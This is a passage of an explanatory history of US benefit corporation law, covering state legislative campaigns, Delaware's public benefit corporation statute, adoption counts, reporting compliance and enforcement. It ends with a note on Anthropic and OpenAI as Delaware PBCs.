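California's legislature adopted the benefit corporation and a rival form, the flexible purpose corporation, at the same time. A working group of lawyers designed the rival form and explained it in *The Flexible Purpose Corporation and Senate Bill 201* (2011). They had at first called it the "H Corporation", for "hybrid". A flexible purpose corporation names at least one special purpose in its charter, and its directors may give that purpose whatever weight they think relevant or ignore it. The company must report on its performance but does not need to use a third-party standard.

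Washington's version, the social purpose corporation, lets a company decide in its charter whether directors are required or merely allowed to consider the social purpose. The charter can also require a report based on an outside standard. Both forms protect directors who want to pursue a mission, but they do less for a minority investor who wants to hold future directors to it, unless a Washington company chooses the stricter terms.

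### Colorado, 2009–2017

B Lab approached a committee of the Colorado Bar Association in September 2009, seven months before Maryland's law, and invited Colorado to become the first state with benefit corporations. The committee was already revising the state's corporation law on directors' duties. It declined to take up the Model and wanted a flexible statute that protected against misuse and did not act as a marketing device for certifiers. Most of what follows comes from Callison's account, so it is the bar's version of events.

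No one introduced a bill in 2010. In January 2011, B Lab's Colorado supporters introduced Senate Bill 11-005, based on the Model, without consulting the committee. The two sides then negotiated and reached a compromise in early spring, but the Senate sponsor withdrew it. LegiScan's *CO SB005* (2011) records that a Senate committee voted 7–0 on 20 April to postpone the bill indefinitely. Callison suspects, but gives no direct evidence, that B Lab arranged the withdrawal through well-connected supporters to stop Colorado from setting an example for other states.

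Supporters tried again with the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 12-182* (2012), which they titled the "Invest in Colorado Act". The bar association now set out to kill the bill and concentrated on the Republican-controlled House. The Democratic Senate passed it, and according to LegiScan, a House committee sent it to the full chamber on 8 May. But by then the session was almost over and the parties were fighting about same-sex civil unions, and the bill never reached a vote on the House floor.

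Governor John Hickenlooper called a special session, mainly for the civil unions bill, and included benefit corporations on the agenda. This time there were two bills. The Senate bill followed the Model. The House bill, which the bar association supported, let shareholders choose the benefit and decide whether to pay for a benefit director, an outside assessment or an annual report. B Lab's side did make some concessions, accepting a right for dissenting shareholders to sell their shares and a clause about charitable solicitation. But according to Lidstone's 2012 article, it rejected the House bill as inconsistent with the legislation B Lab was sponsoring elsewhere. Both bills died in the same House committee. (Callison says that the bar began drafting its own bill in spring 2013, which must be too late, since Lidstone was describing one in May 2012.)

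The bar introduced a new bill in January 2013, after Democrats had won both chambers. A company could choose either general public benefit or one or more specific benefits. Most of the Model's rules applied to companies that chose the first option and were optional for those that chose the second. According to the summary in the Colorado General Assembly's *HB1138* (2013), a company had to prepare a benefit report only if its charter required one. The bill offered the Model's terms to any company that wanted them, which looks like a fair compromise, but it would also have let companies with far lighter obligations call themselves benefit corporations. Callison concluded that B Lab's real concern was the name.

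The Colorado House passed the bill with every Democrat in favor and every Republican against, but a few powerful Senate Democrats opposed it. Delaware's corporate lawyers had just released their own draft, which B Lab had endorsed, so the Colorado bar replaced its text with a near-copy of Delaware's. B Lab then argued that Colorado was not Delaware and insisted on public reporting, and the bar gave in. Hickenlooper signed the act on 15 May 2013, according to LegiScan, before Delaware had enacted its own version. Colorado's act took effect in April 2014.

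The final act requires a two-thirds vote to convert and calls the company a "public benefit corporation" (PBC). Colorado General Assembly's *Update Public Benefit Corporation Requirements* (2017) describes a later change under which companies no longer had to put that status in their names, but instead had to notify people acquiring certain shares. The change also opened the form to limited cooperative associations.

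### Delaware's version

The corporation law section of Delaware's bar wrote the state's statute, and the legislature enacted it without changes in July 2013. B Lab had little chance of blocking a bill written by the section and did not try. When the law took effect on 1 August, *Delaware Embraces Doing Business in a Responsible and Sustainable Way* (Clark and Babson, 2013) welcomed it as part of the same movement, although it lacked much of what Clark had put into the Model.

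A Delaware PBC must name at least one specific public benefit in its charter. The statute defines a public benefit as a positive effect, or a reduction of negative effects, on people, communities or other interests. The company has no duty to create general public benefit, but it must intend to operate "in a responsible and sustainable manner".

Directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of those whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the named benefit. Callison thinks "balance" is less onerous than the Model's duty to consider a long list of factors, but just as hard to define. For example, if a company uses electricity from a coal-burning power station, and the warming climate harms polar bears, the duty leaves open whether its directors have to weigh the bears' interests. He expects that in practice directors will give more weight to stockholders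 and the named benefit than to such distant effects, and that courts will accept this.

The statute also protects directors more explicitly. They satisfy their duties if a decision is informed and disinterested and some people of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. Only stockholders who own at least 2 percent of the shares can sue to enforce the balancing duty. In a listed company, $2 million of shares is enough if that is less than 2 percent. In the earlier example of a listed company worth $5 billion, a plaintiff would need $2 million of shares instead of about $100 million.

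A PBC must report to its stockholders at least every two years. It does not have to publish the report or use a third-party standard unless its charter says so. Making the standard optional removes the requirement that critics thought favored B Lab, but making publication optional leaves customers and neighbors with no right to see the report.

Delaware was at first much stricter than the Model about conversion. An existing corporation needed approval from 90 percent of its stock, and stockholders who did not vote in favor could demand a fair price for their shares. Leaving the form took a two-thirds vote. Delaware lowered the 90 percent requirement to two-thirds in 2015. In 2020 it abolished both special votes, so a simple majority of the outstanding shares can normally adopt or drop PBC status, and it ended the special right to a buyout. The 2020 amendments also made clear that owning shares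 does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest in balancing. If a director without a conflict fails to balance, the failure does not count as bad faith or disloyalty for purposes of personal liability, unless the charter provides otherwise.

The lower voting threshold makes it easier for companies both to adopt benefit status and to drop it. In the soap company example, a buyer with 65 percent of the shares could not end the company's benefit status under the Model, which requires a two-thirds vote. Under Delaware's current law that buyer could, unless the founders had written a higher threshold into the charter. Fisch and Solomon (2021), in *The "Value" of a Public Benefit Corporation*, found that, apart from its designated social purpose, a public benefit corporation does not differ significantly from an ordinary corporation in who controls it.

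Besides Delaware and Colorado, Bloomberg Law lists Tennessee and Puerto Rico as notable exceptions to the Model. Callison welcomed such variety, pointing to the 1990s, when states tried different limited liability company statutes and copied what worked. In *Finding the Benefit in a New Administration*, Asmus (2021) argued instead for uniform legislation.

### The bar's own model

In 2019 the Corporate Laws Committee added chapter 17, on benefit corporations, to the MBCA. The chapter uses Delaware's phrase "responsible and sustainable manner" and gives it a meaning close to the Model's general public benefit. The business must pursue a positive effect on society and the environment as a whole, and that effect must be material for a company of its size and type. A company may also commit itself to a named benefit.

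| | The Model, 2013 | Delaware's act, 2013 | MBCA chapter 17, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required purpose | General public benefit | At least one named benefit | Positive effect on society and the environment as a whole |
| Directors' duty | Consider a list of interests | Balance stockholders, people affected and the named benefit | Pursue the purpose and consider the groups affected |
| Report | Every year, public | Every two years, to stockholders | Every year |
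| Third-party standard | Required | Optional | Optional |
| Vote to convert | Two-thirds of each class | 90 percent | Two-thirds |

The committee ended up closer to Clark than to Callison on the question of corporate purpose, since it did not let a company limit itself to one good cause. It sided with the critics on the third-party standard. It also required directors of companies that choose the form to consider groups other than shareholders. Nearly thirty years earlier, it had refused to give directors of ordinary corporations even express permission to do so.

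Iowa adopted the chapter in 2021 as part of a revision of its general corporation law, which took effect on 1 January 2022.

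## Adoption across the states and the record in practice (2010–2026)

Iowa passed its benefit corporation law after about forty other states had done so. Most of them had started from B Lab's text, and their campaigns had much in common.

### How a state campaign worked

According to Shackelford, Hiller and Ma, in *Unpacking the Rise of Benefit Corporations*, B Lab provided expert testimony, comments on drafts and free legal help with writing bills. It also had a white paper to distribute, *The Need and Rationale for the Benefit Corporation*, in which Clark and Vranka (2013) described demand from business leaders and investors, argued that existing law did not suit them, and explained how the Model Legislation was drafted. Some version of the white paper existed by 2012, since Clark and Babson drew on it for an article published that year.

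Each state campaign needed local people. Patagonia's 2018 guide recommends a working group with a business lawyer, a former lawmaker or lobbyist, graduate students to do the research, and if possible a company or foundation willing to pay for lobbying. It also recommends recruiting entrepreneurs who will say publicly that they plan to adopt the form. Certified B Corps were the obvious place to find them. The guide then advises the group to find a champion in each party's caucus in each chamber, and to make sure the governor, the chambers of commerce and the bar association know about the bill before it is introduced. Their neutrality is usually enough.

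Supporters could truthfully tell legislators that the bill changed no tax law and left existing companies alone. They also predicted that it would attract businesses and jobs. According to the guide, 36 jurisdictions had a law by 2018, and 12 of them had passed it unanimously. Trexler's prediction that legislatures would like a free bill with good publicity had held up well.

### Virginia, 2011

Michael Pirron ran Impact Makers, a technology consulting firm in Richmond that wanted to devote its profits to social causes. He read about Maryland's law and sent a copy to his state delegate, Jennifer McClellan, a Democrat. She introduced a bill on 12 January 2011. The Virginia General Assembly's *VA HB2358* (2011) lists six other patrons, including the Republicans Ben Cline and Scott Lingamfelter. Parker (2012) describes the act as largely based on legislation prepared in other states.

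B Lab argued in written testimony that a business had to either maximize returns for shareholders or become a nonprofit and accept the limits of that form. McClellan told a newspaper that about 15 Virginia companies were interested and pointed out that the bill offered them no tax breaks or other financial incentives.

The business law section of the Virginia Bar Association worked with McClellan to pass the bill, while Colorado's bar was fighting B Lab at about the same time. The Code of Virginia's *Election of status after formation* (2011) requires a unanimous vote for conversion, which the Model does not, and this difference may have helped.

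A House committee approved the bill with 20 of its 22 votes, and it passed both chambers without a vote against it. Governor Bob McDonnell, a Republican, signed it on 26 March, less than eleven weeks after its introduction.

Most of the criticism that Shackelford and colleagues record came afterwards. Daniel Kleinberger, a law professor, said private certification already served the purpose and managers could now blame their losses on good works. Victoria Bjorklund, a retired lawyer for nonprofits, thought consumers would mistake benefit corporations for charities and called the form "ripe for abuse".

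Companies adopted benefit corporation status more slowly than legislatures passed the laws. Virginia had 33 benefit corporations in April 2015 and 46 in March 2016, after 22 joined and nine dissolved or gave up the status. Impact Makers, whose founder had asked for Virginia's law, converted only in 2015, four years after the legislature passed it.

Shackelford and colleagues suggest that the growing number of benefit corporations arguably helped Virginia's economy, but their examples don't support this. They cite Impact Makers' three-year revenue growth of 1,030 percent, a figure from 2012, before the company became a benefit corporation. The benefit corporation story that got the most local press was Liberty Source's promise of 600 jobs at Fort Monroe, but Liberty Source was a Delaware PBC, so Virginia would presumably have got those jobs without passing its own law.

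### Connecticut and Maine, where it took longer

Connecticut's bar association opposed the state's first benefit corporation bill in 2012, and the bill never left committee. The association raised the usual objections about directors' duties, lawsuits, the burden of reporting and the lack of protection for outvoted shareholders. Nobody publicly opposed the second bill in 2013, but the session ended before the Senate voted on it.

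The Connecticut campaign was based full-time at reSET, a Hartford nonprofit that supports social enterprises, and it won over Governor Dannel Malloy. The third bill gave dissenting shareholders the right to sell their shares back and loosened the reporting rules. Twenty-three people and organizations testified for it, including the retirees' association AARP, which thought the form would suit people starting a second career after fifty. The bill passed in 2014 and took effect that October. Twenty companies converted immediately, and the state had 39 active benefit corporations in 2016.

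Maine's campaign in 2015 seemed to have everything the guide later recommended. The Maine Legislature's *An Act To Provide for the Establishment of Benefit Corporations* (2015) follows the Model closely. Erin Herbig, a Democratic representative from Belfast, sponsored the bill, and the cosponsors included the Democratic Speaker of the House and the Republican President of the Senate. The Maine Legislature's *Legislative Digest of Bill Summaries and Enacted Laws* (2015) shows a single favorable committee report, with an amendment that removed the duty to file benefit reports with the state. Both chambers passed the bill in June.

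Governor Paul LePage, a Republican, vetoed the bill on 22 June. In his letter, printed in the Maine House of Representatives' *Legislative Record* (2015), he wrote that Maine already had plenty of legal forms for organizations and did not need a "fence-sitter" that was neither fully for-profit nor fully nonprofit. He called the effort "a waste of time" when legislators could be helping existing businesses grow.

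The House voted 88–56 to override the veto, eight votes short of two-thirds. Susan Austin and Karleton Ward, two of the bill's Republican cosponsors, voted with the governor. The House was not simply deferring to him, since it voted 120–24 and 125–19 the same day to override his vetoes of two public-records bills. Benefit corporations seem to have had broad but weak support in Maine, where legislators would cosponsor a bill that cost nothing but many would not defy the governor over it.

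Herbig, by then a state senator, tried again in 2019 with nearly the same text. Austin cosponsored it again, according to the Maine Legislature's *An Act Concerning the Establishment of Benefit Corporations* (2019). The Maine Legislature's *Fiscal Note* (2019) reads "No fiscal impact". This time the committee split, according to the Maine Legislature's *Legislative Digest of Bill Summaries and Enacted Laws* (2019). But LePage had left office in January, and the bill passed on 10 June, according to LegiScan's *An Act Concerning the Establishment of Benefit Corporations* (2019), and became law.

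New Mexico's governor, Susana Martinez, also stopped a bill in 2013 by declining to sign it. Mississippi legislators have introduced a bill every year since 2017. The 2025 bill died in committee, like those before it.

Shackelford and colleagues suspect that whether a state passes its law from the top down or from the bottom up affects how many companies later use it. That is plausible, but three states are too few to test it. Connecticut had almost as many benefit corporations after 15 months as Virginia had after nearly five years, but Connecticut's organized campaign is only one of many possible reasons.

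### From seven states to forty-one

Maryland and Vermont passed benefit corporation laws in 2010. California, Hawaii, New Jersey, New York and Virginia brought the total to seven states by the end of 2011. Five more followed in 2012 and seven in 2013, for a total of 19 states and the District of Columbia. By early 2017, 31 jurisdictions had such laws, counting the District. Kansas, Kentucky, Texas and Wisconsin joined later that year, which made 34 states, and Puerto Rico also had a law.

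Counts for 2026 disagree slightly. The best source is the Grunin Center's *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law, 2025–2026* (2026), an annual survey by a research center at New York University's law school. One of its graphics gives 41 states and the District of Columbia, and another gives 42 and the District. It names eight states that have not enacted benefit corporation legislation:

- Alaska
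- Michigan
- Mississippi
- Missouri
- North Carolina
- North Dakota
- South Dakota
- Wyoming

That leaves 42, but the extra state is probably Washington. It was not among the 34 states in 2018, and its own form is the looser social purpose corporation, which the survey counts separately. Without Washington, the total is 41 states. The seven that joined after 2018 are Alabama, Georgia, Iowa, Maine, New Mexico, Ohio and Oklahoma. (The Grunin Center's online tracker shows only 39 states, with the latest enactment in 2021.)

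Most of these states follow the Model. According to information B Lab provided for Patagonia's guide in May 2018, it was in effect in 28 states and the District of Columbia. Maine's 2019 law also follows it. Colorado's act is close to Delaware's. Texas also borrowed from Delaware; CSC's *Texas*, a summary by a corporate filing company, describes a statement to shareholders at least every two years about the benefit named in the company's charter. Kansas uses Delaware's name for the form, and Tennessee also departs from the Model. Iowa follows chapter 17 of the MBCA.

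Abroad, Italy has adopted a benefit corporation law. Britain has a different form for social enterprises, the community interest company.

States have almost stopped passing new laws. The Grunin Center found three bills on any kind of social enterprise in 2025, and the only one to pass created an "employment social enterprise" in Indiana. The center leaves open whether the market is saturated or interest has fallen, though some slowdown was inevitable with so few states left to adopt a law.

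Politics may also have made it harder to pass benefit corporation laws in the remaining states. In 2025, states enacted 27 measures against the use of environmental, social and governance (ESG) criteria in business and investment, and four in favor. Missouri, North Carolina and Wyoming, which have no benefit corporation law, passed measures directing those who manage money to focus on financial factors. But so did Ohio, Oklahoma and Utah, which have benefit corporation laws. A state can evidently oppose ESG and still accept benefit corporations, perhaps because the form is optional.

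### How many companies use the form

Nobody knows. Most states publish no list of their benefit corporations, and some registries don't distinguish them from other companies. Patagonia's guide said in 2018 that more than 5,000 American companies had taken the form. The Grunin Center searched state records and found usable public data in 13 jurisdictions:

| Jurisdiction | Benefit corporations |
|---|---|
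| Colorado | 3,057 |
| New York | 2,170 |
| Oregon | 433 |
| Connecticut | 350 |
| Georgia | 229 |
| West Virginia | 160 |
| Vermont | 104 |
| Montana | 103 |
| Minnesota | 87 |
| Indiana | 47 |
| District of Columbia | 35 |
| Arkansas | 32 |
| Nebraska | 17 |

These add up to 6,824, and three-quarters of them are in Colorado and New York. The total leaves out companies in California, Maryland and above all Delaware, which the center expects to be one of the main states for the form. It also includes companies that have lapsed. Only about 1,000 of Colorado's companies were in good standing in April 2026, and other registries do not always separate active companies from defunct ones. The center's figure therefore can't show whether use has grown since 2018.

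Benefit corporations are rare. Andrew Verstein, a law professor at UCLA, has built a database of nearly all business formations in the United States, about 100 million. Even if the true number of benefit corporations were ten times the center's count, they would make up less than a tenth of one percent of those formations.

Some businesses that might have become benefit corporations may have instead formed benefit LLCs, which are limited liability companies with a similar public commitment. Oregon lists more than 3,000 benefit LLCs and 433 benefit corporations. An LLC is generally easier to set up, so it is a natural choice for a small business. The center found no other state with nearly as many benefit LLCs, and does not know whether Oregon's law is more attractive or its records are just better.

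State registries contain little information about the size of benefit corporations. Patagonia's guide lists some substantial companies that use the form, including Patagonia, Kickstarter, King Arthur Flour, Eileen Fisher and DanoneWave. These companies show that a benefit corporation can be large and profitable, but the typical one may be closer to the pet store and the coffee importer that were interested in Maryland's law in 2010.

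Financial incentives are scarce, so they probably explain little of why companies become benefit corporations. San Francisco gives benefit corporations a 4 percent preference when they bid for city contracts. Philadelphia offered a $4,000 tax credit, but to Certified B Corps rather than benefit corporations.

### Reports and investors

The evidence on reporting is old. According to Patagonia's guide, Murray found in 2014 that fewer than ten percent of benefit corporations complied with the duty to report annually. Missing reports on this scale undermine the Model's design more than a few bad reports would, because Clark and Babson relied on fraud suits and market pressure in place of an audit, and both require a report.

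Investors have not shunned the form, as some lawyers feared they would. The guide reports more than $1.4 billion in deals for start-ups that were benefit corporations or Certified B Corps in roughly the year after May 2017. Because that figure includes companies that were certified but not legally benefit corporations, and has no comparison group of ordinary start-ups, it can't show whether benefit status made raising money easier or harder. Davis Smith, a serial entrepreneur who founded a benefit corporation, said an investor put off by the form was "not the right investor for us", which suggests that investors' doubts about the form do come up.

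### What the certification requires

B Lab's certification gives companies a reason to use these laws apart from investors or courts. Patagonia's guide warns that a Certified B Corp may have to become a benefit corporation to keep its certification.

This requirement probably led some companies to become benefit corporations. Impact Makers, which was certified years before it converted, may be one of them. The requirement also makes the number of benefit corporations a less reliable measure of demand for the legal form itself.

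### Enforcement, and two AI companies

The Grunin Center's 2026 discussion of enforcement still cites no decided benefit enforcement proceeding. The Model's limits on lawsuits are a likelier reason for the absence of decisions than companies keeping their promises, which the reporting figures make hard to believe. Whole Foods was an ordinary corporation when activist investors pushed it into a sale to Amazon in 2017. John Mackey, its chief executive, said afterward that he would have loved to test the benefit corporation form against them.

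The most prominent users of the form are now two artificial intelligence companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. Both are Delaware PBCs, so they are subject to Delaware's lighter reporting rules rather than the Model's. OpenAI has promised to report more than Delaware requires. When its for-profit arm became OpenAI Group PBC in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware to publish a report on its mission at least once a year, though the agreement sets no metrics or outside benchmark. The attorneys general had leverage because they regulate charities and a nonprofit controls OpenAI, not because of benefit corporation law. The form also left both companies plenty of freedom. In February 2026 Anthropic refused a contract with the US Department of War over limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and OpenAI signed one. The Grunin Center concludes that benefit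 status was not a constraint in that case, and it doubts that smaller companies that drift from their missions will attract an attorney general's attention at all.
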